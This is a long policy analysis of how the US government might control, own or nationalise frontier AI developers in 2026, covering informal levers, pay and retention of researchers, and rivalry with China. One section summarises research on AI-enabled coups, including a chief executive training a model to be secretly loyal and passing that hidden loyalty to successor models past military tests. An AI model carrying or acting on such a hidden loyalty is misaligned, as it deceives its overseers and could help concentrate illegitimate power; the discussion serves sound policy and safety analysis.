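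A good economic argument supports their position. A thief who copied a developer's best weights would gain a head start of several months. The developer would lose some sales, and the country would lose part of its lead over its rivals. The developer has no commercial reason to spend money preventing the country's loss, so it will probably spend less on security than the country would want.

The simplest way to control a developer is through a contract. Companies that handle sensitive defence information must already follow cybersecurity rules and report breaches. The Pentagon could write stricter terms for AI developers, such as outside audits, guarded data centres and security clearances for anyone with access to the model weights. But these terms would bind only companies that choose to sign a contract. By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon gave up the easiest way to impose security rules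 on a developer whose models are among the most worth stealing.

The government could also offer protection. Intelligence agencies know more than any company about foreign spies, and could warn developers about particular threats, help vet new staff or test their defences. Developers would probably welcome much of this, and none of it requires a new law.

Compulsory rules for companies without contracts would be harder to justify legally and would reach further into the business. A clearance normally requires citizenship, so officials who demanded clearances would be deciding which researchers could work on the next model. If they classified some of the research, they would also decide what a developer could publish or discuss with its partners. Cheng and Katzke also list limits on researchers' foreign travel. The June letter already imposed a similar restriction by barring Anthropic's foreign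 employees from the company's newest models. Whether such rules would be worth it depends a great deal on how researchers would react to working under them.

### What the government gained

The 2026 measures gave the government more access and considerable power to direct developers, but not control of them. Officials have not appointed any developer's executives, set its budget or chosen what it trains next.

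| Measure | Gain for the government | Degree of power | Company's consent | After a change of president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain-risk designation (March) | No concession from Anthropic | None | Not needed | Stands until officials or a court lift it |
| Order on early access (June) | Up to 30 days with new models | Access | Needed | The successor can revoke it |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Power over who used two models | Direction | Not needed | Already over, but the export law remains |
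| Anthropic's commitments (June) | Earlier testing, compute, a stricter filter | Access and some direction | Given under pressure | Depends on the company |
| Approval of partner lists (July) | A say over the first users | Direction | Officially needed | Depends on the successor |
| Release reviews (since August) | Testing, and influence over release dates | Access and some direction | Officially needed | Depends on the successor |

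It is hard to tell whether developers' cooperation after 12 June was voluntary. In May, AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 on its own schedule, but it had just seen the government take Anthropic's best product off the market.

Little of this system would bind the next president. Trump could repeal Biden's order on his first day because it was only an order, and the next president could repeal Trump's in the same way. Export-control law would remain, along with a precedent for using it against a model. The James Madison Institute warned in May that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for whoever inherits it. A new president who wanted to restrict a developer could send a letter like Lutnick's without reviving any of Trump's arrangements.

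Cheng and Katzke's forecast has held up well so far. The government responded to a national-security worry by combining several levers, and Trump ruled out nationalisation in October. But a list of thirteen groups of levers would fit almost any policy short of a takeover, so the forecast was unlikely to be wrong. They also expected pressure to build more gradually than it has. Their illustrative scenario for 2027 included little more than government liaisons, joint research and some limits on where researchers could work and travel. In 2026, the government took two models off the market, ten days after promising not to require licences.

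The events of 2026 don't settle whether the critics' reply is right, because officials' fear of Mythos was limited to hackers getting it, and they could reduce that danger by restricting who could use it. If officials thought a model could win a war, they would be tempted to take over its development as well as its distribution, and these tools would help them less with that.

The record also suggests that informal control has limits. The government has got companies to delay releases and restrict access, but months of pressure have not got Anthropic to agree to military uses it opposes. An owner could have replaced the executives who refused. Informal control also doesn't extend to foreign developers. Restricting Fable, for example, had no effect on Kimi K2.7, which could find the same flaws.

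### Speed and accountability

The best argument for informal control is that it is fast and reversible. Lutnick's letter arrived about a day after Amazon's warning, and the government lifted the controls 18 days later. No government could buy or nationalise a developer, or reverse either step, nearly as fast. Kupor adds that fixed rules would soon be out of date, and told Curi that the worst policy would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulations on it. He has a point, since a threshold that Congress wrote in 2024 would by now have missed Mythos-style hacking or caught dozens of harmless models.

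But some effects of an order remain after it is reversed. Fable's customers got their model back, but OpenAI had already changed its plans for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's new commitments stayed in place. Businesses that had built products on Fable also learned that they could lose access to it on a Friday evening without notice.

The main objection is that nobody outside the government and a few companies can tell whether officials are using this power properly. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened. But with an unpublished framework, voters would have no way to find out, and a developer that depended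 on the government's goodwill might not tell them.

The June episode already raises this problem. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and noted that the government's feud with Anthropic made its motives hard to judge. Officials had acted on a report from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Rasser thinks this answers the fear that an AI regulator would fall under the industry's influence, because in June the government acted on one company's word with no standard process for checking it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reports a similar complaint from members of Congress about an "ad-hoc" strategy.

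The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers might learn which techniques worry the agency most. Officials could still publish which kinds of model the framework covers, how long a review may last, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal.

Governments can act quickly and still follow rules. The SEC can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days without holding a hearing first, and it publishes the order. Clayton ran the agency for more than three years, so he knows this power well. Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power to halt a model for a short, fixed period, after which officials would have to give their reasons and defend them in court.

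Several of the critics want something close to this. Rasser proposes an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers and protection against political and industry pressure. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Such a statute would give officials a firmer power than they have now and would outlast the president who signed it. But officials would then have to explain how they used that power, which may be why the administration has not asked for such a law.

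## The case for keeping developers private

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any government ownership or close control of AI developers. In June 2026 he argued that Senator Sanders's plan for a 50% stake, the Trump administration's proposed "partnerships" and outright nationalisation all rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He expects state involvement to slow innovation and give officials power over what people can read and say. Other writers, many of whom want strict regulation, add that a national AI project would worsen the rivalry with China.

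### Innovation

Thierer first argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach or product will work. In a market, many companies try different things and investors stop funding the failures. If the government co-owned the developers, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which uses of AI were acceptable. Companies would then put more effort into pleasing officials.

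His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under constant pressure to protect the companies it regulates. President Carter later put him in charge of the board, and Kahn decided it was best to abolish it. In forty years the board had not let a single new airline into the main national routes. Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and xAI in 2023, and a similar board for AI might well have kept both out.

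But the airlines were private, as were most of the telephone companies and broadcasters Thierer also mentions. This history is therefore strongest as evidence against officials steering and protecting private companies, which is closer to Washington's informal controls of 2026 than to nationalisation. On state ownership itself, he cites OECD reports of political interference and inefficiency in state-owned companies. He also points out that the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop it from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

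Thierer is probably right that state managers would be worse at turning AI research into products, even if no researchers left after a takeover. His argument is much weaker against a small non-voting stake, which would not let officials make the company's decisions. And people who think AI is developing dangerously fast would welcome slower innovation, at least if foreign developers slowed down too.

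### A central government AI

David Sacks, who chairs the president's science advisory council, answered Sanders on 5 June with a different argument. American conservatives already fear a central bank digital currency, a form of money that could let the government track or block payments. He told them to worry even more about "Central Government AI", which he called "a system with even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior", as Ma reported. NewsX's *AI will curate reality* also quotes his warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He imagined a government using AI to rewrite history, watch its citizens and give benefits only to people who behaved as it wished.

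Sanders's bill would not create such a system, because it would leave several competing companies and give the government's votes to a bipartisan commission. Sacks's warning applies better to a single national project. Officials can also pressure speech without owning anything. Thierer cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. A week after Sacks's post, the government forced Anthropic, in which it owned no stake, to withdraw two models.

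Techdirt accuses technology investors of hypocrisy for attacking President Biden's mostly voluntary AI policies but staying silent when Trump wanted shares in AI companies. Sacks did speak up on the day Trump praised the idea of a public "partnership", but he criticised Sanders rather than the president.

Private ownership provides some check on the government. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. If Anthropic had been state-owned, the government could have dismissed its managers for refusing. But the Pentagon soon turned to OpenAI, and one company's refusal has little effect unless its competitors refuse the same things.

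### How a few people could seize power

Sacks worried about what a government could do to its citizens. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. The paper describes how a small group could take over the government itself.

Even a dictator currently needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, and AI systems that could do all these jobs would remove that protection. Forethought has in mind systems far more capable than those of 2025. These future systems could outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers.

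A president might use autonomous drones and robots to seize power. The armed forces could buy them hurriedly during a crisis, and the president could insist that the machines obey him as commander-in-chief. If their developers responded by training them to follow both the law and his orders, without settling which comes first, some of them might carry out an illegal order. He wouldn't need to control the whole military, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out of the way.

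A president could also seize power more slowly, without robots. He could replace civil servants with obedient AI systems, use them to enforce the law selectively against opponents, and get better political advice than anyone else. Eventually no institution would be strong enough to stop him.

A company's chief executive could take a more secretive route by replacing his researchers with AI systems that obey him and having them train the next model to be secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successor and pass on the loyalty. Years later, the armed forces could buy a descendant that had passed all their tests.

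Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, but Forethought accepts that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would have been very difficult in 2025. The military scenarios also require armed forces to deploy many autonomous weapons with poor safeguards, which generals have their own reasons to avoid. The slower route seems more plausible because each step could look like an ordinary efficiency measure.

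A single national project would make all of this easier. No outside developer would have good enough tools to check its models for secret loyalties, and the armed forces could not use one developer's systems to monitor another's. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to share its best models. Forethought therefore recommends against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

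### The same power in private hands

One objection is that private ownership would leave this power with executives whom the public didn't elect and can't vote out, such as Anthropic's founders.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) develops this reply. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first developer of AGI might become powerful enough to be in effect a world government. Nobody designed company boards to control political power. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the company's rules held, its largest shareholders would be in charge, and they represent a small part of society. Forethought argues that this possibility makes a government-led project more desirable, preferably one run jointly by several democracies, but doesn't claim that such a project would be best overall.

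The best objection to the paper's argument appears in the same paper. It is that a private company is the least likely kind of developer to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more physical force, can monitor the company and can take it over if necessary. Nobody inside the country has that kind of power over a project the president controls, since Congress and the courts could object but don't command an army.

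When a government oversees a private developer, a dangerous plan can require the agreement of both, whereas a state developer would need only the government's. This protection fails if officials and executives work together, or if officials don't know what the company has built. In 2025 Forethought noted that developers did not have to publicly disclose what their internal models could do. Its concern about coups is therefore a good argument for keeping developers private under close supervision, but a poor one for leaving them unsupervised.

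### Rivalry with China

A national project might also provoke other countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a stand-off in which a state can expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid it makes for AI dominance. Schmidt, who used to run Google, and his co-authors warned that a US "Manhattan Project" for AI could trigger a pre-emptive strike by a country such as China, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project-style super-intelligent AI race*.

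Corin Katzke, who co-wrote the 2024 forecast of soft nationalisation, makes a related argument with Gideon Futerman in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, two assumptions that people use to justify a race. But they argue that if China could steal the American project's work, the United States would gain little from being first, and if China couldn't steal it, it would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded.

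Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a "trust dilemma". In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, a country scores 10*p* on average by holding back and 1 + *p* by racing. On these numbers, it should hold back whenever *p* is above one in nine.

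The result depends on the low score for winning alone. Katzke and Futerman think victory would be worth little because the winner would have risked a war, might lose control of its AI, and could lose its own democracy to whoever controlled the system. A government that valued winning alone at more than 10 would want to race whatever the other country did. Many people who call for a national project seem to value winning that highly.

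China may not be trying to win an AI race yet. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that the United States has let Nvidia sell some of its advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. If they are right, an American national project could start the race that its supporters think is already under way. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, describes a similar self-fulfilling prophecy and adds that governments focused on security would neglect civilian uses such as health care.

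These are arguments against racing, though, and private American developers already race to build the most capable models. Chinese officials can read their announcements. A secret military project would probably alarm China more, but keeping developers private would not end the rivalry. Barnett and Scher also point out that a single project could make it easier to slow down or halt later, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate.

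The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed making private development less threatening by letting people around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Foreign shareholders would then gain from an American company's success. *Open Global Investment*, a review of his proposal, notes that the plan assumes secure property rights and no nationalisation, conditions that do not hold everywhere. China, for example, limits foreign investment.

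### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these considerations together. It describes itself as a rough research note, but it sets out both sides in unusual detail.

A single project would end competition between Western developers, who might otherwise neglect safety to get ahead. But regulation could also reduce that pressure, and competitors sometimes improve safety by examining each other's models or publishing research to look responsible. A single project could widen or narrow the United States' lead over China. Combining all the West's computers might widen it, allowing more time to pause when the technology became dangerous. But China might centralise its own development in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project.

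A single government project would have no competitors able to expose its misconduct, and it would work more closely with the president than private developers do. The public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, since nobody would be competing to sell it. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but it could later withdraw that permission, whereas competing companies have to keep selling good models to survive.

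A single project would have fewer systems to secure, and the intelligence agencies would protect it better. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks centralisation would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and other less capable thieves than from China.

Forethought mainly concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This guess could be wrong if, for example, only a single project could be secure enough, or regulation failed to control competition between companies. The authors also put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%, and readers who think it is much higher might prefer one project.

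Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. That seems right, since several badly regulated companies could be worse than one well-run project, and it makes Thierer's broad opposition to state control less useful. Forethought has since moved some way towards public control. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours an international project, although its author still worries that such a project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

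Forethought disputes the claim that rising training costs make centralisation inevitable. It argues that a market can support two developers if revenue is more than twice the cost of training. Anthropic's revenue meets that condition even with OpenAI and Google competing for the same customers, so the market currently has room for several developers.

### Alternatives to state control

Supporters of private development disagree about how much to regulate it. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry, and he objects to licensing and lengthy reviews. Forethought wants laws and contracts that let outsiders examine frontier developers closely, and would consider requiring approval for the most dangerous work.

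Independent audits are central to Forethought's plan. Ordinary tests may not reveal a secret loyalty, so auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code that trained it. A separate team would try to insert a secret loyalty without being caught, to test the company's defences.

Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several developers, so that no single company could compromise all of it. The Pentagon instead narrowed its choice of developers by excluding Anthropic. To stop one developer from getting too far ahead, a government could make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one, though Thierer would presumably object.

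Governments could also make developers liable for the harm their models cause. Developers would then have a reason to prevent it, and officials wouldn't need to tell them how. But liability works badly for the largest disasters. An engineered pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, and even Anthropic would go bankrupt long before it had paid. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers might refuse to cover the worst cases.

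These measures would satisfy some of the government's motives better than others. Taxes can share AI's wealth without giving officials power over the companies. Contracts with several suppliers would give agencies good models for nearly all their work, but the government would have to accept that all of them might refuse a particular use.

The audits and liability Thierer proposes would make developers more careful, but preventing accidents would also require a regulator with the legal power to stop a dangerous model. With that power, a government could get much of the safety benefit of ownership.

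Private competition is the least effective way to keep AI from rivals. Each additional developer gives spies another place to steal weights, and a company may have good commercial reasons to publish its models or sell them abroad. The controls needed to prevent this would take away much of the independence that Thierer and Sacks want to protect.

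## Whether the researchers would stay

Most arguments for state control assume that a developer would keep producing frontier models after the state took over. That depends on a few thousand people who are free to leave. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a public mission to attract such people. jhallard and Lockwood, who have both worked in the industry, expect many of the best to go elsewhere.

### What a government cannot compel

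A frontier developer depends heavily on its staff because some are hard to replace. jhallard says a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th. Researchers' expertise is also narrow. Someone who can keep a huge training run numerically stable may know little about reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, so a company that loses one specialist can't simply promote another.

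Researchers can change jobs easily. California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, and a law that took effect in 2024 extends the ban to agreements signed in other states. English law protects staff less, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing researchers in London to stay out of the industry for up to a year. Congress could override California's rule, but a non-compete can only keep researchers from joining rivals and can't make them continue their research.

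None of the five routes lets a government order researchers to work. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government contracts ahead of others, but it excludes employment contracts. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and American courts will not order someone to keep doing a job. Conscription comes closest to an exception. Congress used it to draft doctors during the Korean War and could in theory use it to draft AI researchers.

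Drafted researchers would probably do poor work, and their managers might not notice. jhallard writes that nobody can make a researcher "show up and sprint 80 hours a week". Experiments can fail for no clear reason, so an official would find it hard to tell whether a researcher had really tried.

The government has the most power over researchers on visas. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled staff, has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor. jhallard suggests that officials could speed up renewals for companies that cooperate and slow them for others. This might push researchers from one American employer to another, but it would also give them a reason to leave the country.

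### Recruiting for a state developer

A new state developer starts with no staff, so it has to recruit researchers as well as keep them. Pay is the most obvious obstacle. The top rate on the ordinary federal pay scale is $197,200 in 2026. An agency can pay up to $253,100 for a few critical posts, but needs the president's approval to pay more. A contractor-operated laboratory can set its own salaries, but in 2025 the government would reimburse only about $670,000 per person.

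For comparison, a researcher might earn a salary of $400,000, which is in the usual range for developers' job adverts, plus $1.5 million a year in shares, reportedly about the average for all OpenAI employees in 2025. The total of $1.9 million is reasonable for a good researcher, since Anthropic's wage bill is more than $1.2 million a year per employee, and that average includes many people who do no research. The table gives the cost of topping up the pay of 500 such researchers to what they earn now.

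| Employer | Most it can normally pay | Gap for one researcher | Gap for 500, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil service, ordinary scale | $197,200 | $1.70 million | $851 million |
| Civil service, critical post | $253,100 | $1.65 million | $823 million |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | about $670,000 | $1.23 million | $615 million |

If 25 of the 500 were stars who earned $20 million each, the gap on the ordinary scale would rise to about $1.3 billion. That is still only around 6% of what Anthropic spends on compute at its mid-2026 rate, so a government that could afford to build a frontier developer could also afford to pay its researchers. But Congress would have to change the pay rules, and voters would have to accept some public employees earning fifty times as much as the president.

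Politicians have objected to much smaller sums. The Tennessee Valley Authority can set its own pay, but in 2020 President Trump called its chief executive's pay of about $8 million ridiculous. He dismissed the chairman on the same day, mainly because the authority was outsourcing work to foreigners. Both objections could be raised against employing AI researchers, many of whom are very well paid and foreign.

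Even matching their pay might not be enough, as Meta's failure to return to the frontier suggests. In the summer of 2025 it offered far more than the going rate to staff a new "superintelligence" laboratory. Sam Altman said some of his employees at OpenAI had turned down signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta did recruit dozens of researchers, including several who had worked on OpenAI's most important models. Within two months at least three had left, two of them to return to OpenAI. jhallard thinks a strong team needs not only talented people but also the right mix of colleagues, leaders and mission, which he says an "expensive pool of talent" can lack.

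Salary comparisons leave out the money researchers could lose on their shares. Federal ethics rules bar government employees from working on matters that affect the value of their own shares. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to a state competitor would normally forfeit any shares that had not vested (become theirs to keep) and would have to sell the rest or get a waiver. The law lets them postpone the tax on the sale, but they would still give up any later gains.

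Hiring is slow too. The average federal appointment takes about 100 days, and a top-secret clearance has recently taken around eight months, while a private developer can make an offer within days. Most civil-service jobs require citizenship, as does a normal clearance. The think tank MacroPolo found that, of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022, 37% had taken their first degree there and 38% in China. Some of those educated abroad have since become citizens, but a citizens-only rule would still exclude a large part of the field, and the security checks would put off others.

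Cleared staff must also submit their writing for review before they publish it, in some cases for the rest of their lives. This would have been a serious deterrent ten years ago, when AI researchers made their reputations by publishing. It matters less now that frontier developers keep most of their important results secret. A researcher who wants to publish freely will probably prefer a university to either the government or a frontier developer.

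The government has some ways around its own rules. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, recruits about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. That may work well for modernising a tax system, but at a frontier developer, people would leave at about the time they had learned how everything worked. Universities can lend staff to agencies on their university salaries, but companies, which employ most of the relevant people, can't use the same scheme.

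A contractor-operated laboratory solves more of these problems. Its staff fall outside the civil service's pay scale, hiring procedures and criminal conflict-of-interest law. It can employ foreigners on unclassified work, as the national laboratories already do. The law also allows agencies to make exceptions to the reimbursement limit for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. But the laboratory could not offer shares, and if the government classified the whole project, the clearance problem would return. The best version would probably require clearances only for the few people who handle the weights or work on military uses.

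Britain shows that a state can recruit leading researchers for much less than they could earn elsewhere. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, pays technical staff up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000). Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It offered them early access to several companies' models, freedom to publish much of their work, and a purpose that many safety researchers already shared.

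This is good evidence against Lockwood's view that an affordable, mission-driven AI workforce is "patently absurd", but weaker evidence that a state could staff a frontier developer. The institute tests models and studies safeguards, which takes fewer people and different skills than training a frontier model. Its mission also appeals to people who worry about AI, some of whom would refuse to help a government build a more powerful model, especially for its armed forces.

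### After a purchase

A government that buys a developer has an easier task, because the staff already work there. Just after the sale, they would have the same colleagues, projects and salaries, but would be much less certain about what would happen to their shares.

Developers usually grant shares that vest over about four years. If the government bought the whole company, there would be no more shares to vest, and the government would have to replace them, most simply with cash paid on the same schedule. A researcher with three years left at $1.5 million a year would be owed $4.5 million, and 500 such researchers would be owed $2.25 billion. Most would have a good reason to stay until the last payment, but much less reason to stay after it.

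Cash would also not grow in value as shares can. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, so shares it granted in the autumn had roughly doubled in value by the end of the winter. Staff who expect more growth like this would want extra money to give it up. The government could promise bonuses tied to the company's value, but a wholly state-owned company has no share price, and the government might restrict its sales for security reasons.

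A controlling stake has an advantage here over a full purchase. If the government bought 60% and left 40% on the stock market, the company could keep paying its staff in shares. The staff would worry about what the government might do to the share price, but they would still gain if the company did well.

Private takeovers give a rough idea of how many researchers would leave. In *Predictable Exodus*, a study of American high-tech start-ups, J. Daniel Kim of the Wharton School found that 33% of employees whose company was bought left within a year, compared with 12% of similar people the buyers had hired directly. He argues that more of the acquired workers left because they had not chosen their new employer. Researchers would not have chosen to work for the state either, and many joined their companies partly for ideological reasons. Losing a third of them in the first year therefore seems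 a reasonable starting guess for a purchase, though the loss could be much lower if the government visibly left the company alone.

Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 went far better than that. DeepMind kept much of its independence and its leading scientists, and it is still at the frontier. Google could offer it more computing power and higher pay. A government could perhaps match the computing power.

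The bailouts of 2009 are a more encouraging example of public control. Kenneth Feinberg, whom the Treasury put in charge of pay at seven rescued companies, cut the cash salaries of their best-paid staff by about 90% on average. By his account, about 85% of those people were still in their jobs the next spring. But some of the staff who could most easily find other jobs had left before his ruling, and unemployment was close to 10%. AI researchers have far more job offers than bankers and car executives had in 2009.

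Anthropic's staff might have a say before any purchase. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. A buyer who had won over the trust could therefore still fail to acquire the company if it had alienated the staff.

### After a nationalisation

Compulsory transfer raises all the same problems with pay and shares, and adds resentment. Under a nationalisation law, the government could promise staff the same cash for their unvested shares as a friendly buyer would, but they would still feel that nobody had asked them.

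The closest precedent for a sudden change of control against the wishes of a developer's staff comes from a private company, OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had said it would have jobs for all of them. Altman was back in charge within a week. The board had the legal power it needed, but it would have lost almost all of the company's staff if they had carried out their threat.

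Some features of that episode made the threat unusually strong. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, so nobody had to leave alone. The dismissal had also put at risk a sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. And they had one simple demand, the return of the dismissed chief executive. A government could weaken a similar revolt by keeping the chief executive, protecting the value of the staff's shares and making sure that no single rival could hire everyone.

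Researchers would tend to leave in groups, because their work is more valuable and enjoyable when good colleagues stay. If ten respected people left a team of fifty, some of the other forty would follow, including people who would never have left first. A government that watched only the overall resignation rate might notice the problem too late.

If the government nationalised only one developer, its American rivals could hire the unhappy staff within weeks. Nationalising all the developers at once would close off those jobs, as it did for railway workers in 1917. Researchers could still found companies too small for the law to cover, retire, or go abroad to cities such as London, Paris and Toronto, which already have many AI researchers. Lockwood thinks several countries have the space, power and money for a large AI industry, and he points out that some people could work for it remotely.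 In one of jhallard's four long-run outcomes, the frontier moves to foreign companies and open-source projects because American researchers would rather work there.

Not all researchers would object on principle, and their reaction would depend on what the government wanted the company for. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). A government that took over developers to slow them down might keep many of the researchers who worry most about safety but lose those who joined to build things quickly, while one that wanted to win a military race might lose the safety researchers instead.

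### Staff under outside pressure

Controlling a company from outside disturbs its staff least, because they keep their employer, their shares and usually their projects. They may still object to particular demands. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

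Staff protested again during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. By the day of the Pentagon's deadline, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and others signed later. In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Anthropic in court. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's new Pentagon contract. OpenAI strengthened the contract's wording on domestic surveillance within days, though customers were also putting pressure on the company.

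In 2023, more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when they lost their chief executive, whereas in 2026 only 1–2% had signed the letter about military uses by the deadline. Most employees seem willing to tolerate a contract they dislike. But signing was riskier than the 2023 threat, because employees were criticising a government as well as their own managers, so more of them probably agreed with the letter than signed it.

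A government that keeps its demands narrow can therefore expect to lose few people. Staff are most likely to leave over demands that change their own working lives. For example, if the government had made the June restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees permanent, those employees could not have done their jobs, and many would have had to look for new ones.

### The spiral of decline

Each departure might lead to others. jhallard describes a scenario in which the government gradually forces an uncooperative developer to do what it wants. He calls it a thought experiment and expects many of the details to be wrong. The scenario begins when the government compels the company to train a version of its model without the refusals that officials dislike.

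1. **Work slows down.** People stop working late. They write more to protect themselves and take less initiative. The modified model arrives, but it takes twice as long as normal.
2. **A few important people leave.** Three or four go within a month, probably senior alignment researchers, whose work the order affected most and who can afford to give up their shares. Their teams have to reorganise, and new people have to learn how fragile software works. The delay spreads to projects that have nothing to do with the government.
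3. **Investors take fright.** They had valued the company on the assumption that it would keep improving quickly. They now have to allow for the risk that the state takes its technology. A lower valuation makes it harder to raise money, and the company has already promised to buy huge amounts of compute.
4. **The government steps in.** The company owes too much to too many important suppliers for the government to let it fail. The government guarantees its debts and in return gets board seats, reports and more classified work. Clearances split the staff into groups that can't talk freely to each other.
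5. **Customers and the remaining staff leave.** Shares are now worth less than when employees received them, so the people who came for the money go too. Customers see a worse product and switch when their contracts end. The company loses revenue and also the usage data that helped it to train the next model.

The government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The first two stages are plausible, and the takeover and protest figures above fit them fairly well. The evidence so far fits the third poorly. jhallard expected that merely showing nationalisation to be possible would lower valuations across the industry, but Anthropic carried out an enormous share sale in November despite the Pentagon's threats, the June export controls and the Sanders bill. Investors presumably thought the threats unlikely to succeed or the profits worth the risk.

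Developers also depend less on investors than they did when he described them as far from profitable. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and it had about $131 billion on hand before its listing. It could survive for a long time without new loans or share sales.

Losing customers would be dangerous for Anthropic because of its compute commitments. If its revenue fell by a tenth every quarter for a year, starting from the $16.8 billion it took in the third quarter of 2026, it would end the year taking about $11 billion a quarter. Tully puts the compute contracts it cannot cancel at about $440 billion. The payments are unlikely to be even, but spread equally over ten years they would come to $11 billion a quarter, leaving nothing for wages or anything else. Anthropic signed those contracts because it expected to grow a great deal. Its savings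 would give it a few years to recover, and a government could extend that by paying the bills, but jhallard expects the extra supervision that would come with the money to slow the company down.

The scenario also assumes that the government targets only one company and that healthy rivals gain whatever it loses. If the government put equal pressure on every American developer, staff and customers would have fewer places to go, so each company would decline more slowly. But the country's lead over China might shrink faster, because the whole American industry would be slowing down.

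### Whether automation weakens the staff's position

All of this assumes that developers will keep needing hundreds of exceptional people, and jhallard concedes that they may not. He expects AI to replace support, operations and finance staff before software engineers, and he thinks the last 50 people in the building might keep their power indefinitely. But he thinks that in the long run the state will most likely wait until automation lets it take control without breaking anything, which he calls "nationalization by patience".

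Three developers gave evidence in the second half of 2026 on how far automation has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the most detailed. In October, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of the research jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of the increase may have come from researchers learning which jobs to hand over, rather than from better agents.

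The averages cover large differences between tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. A government that had lost its engineers could leave an agent to watch a training run overnight, but it would still need people to get the finished model to its users.

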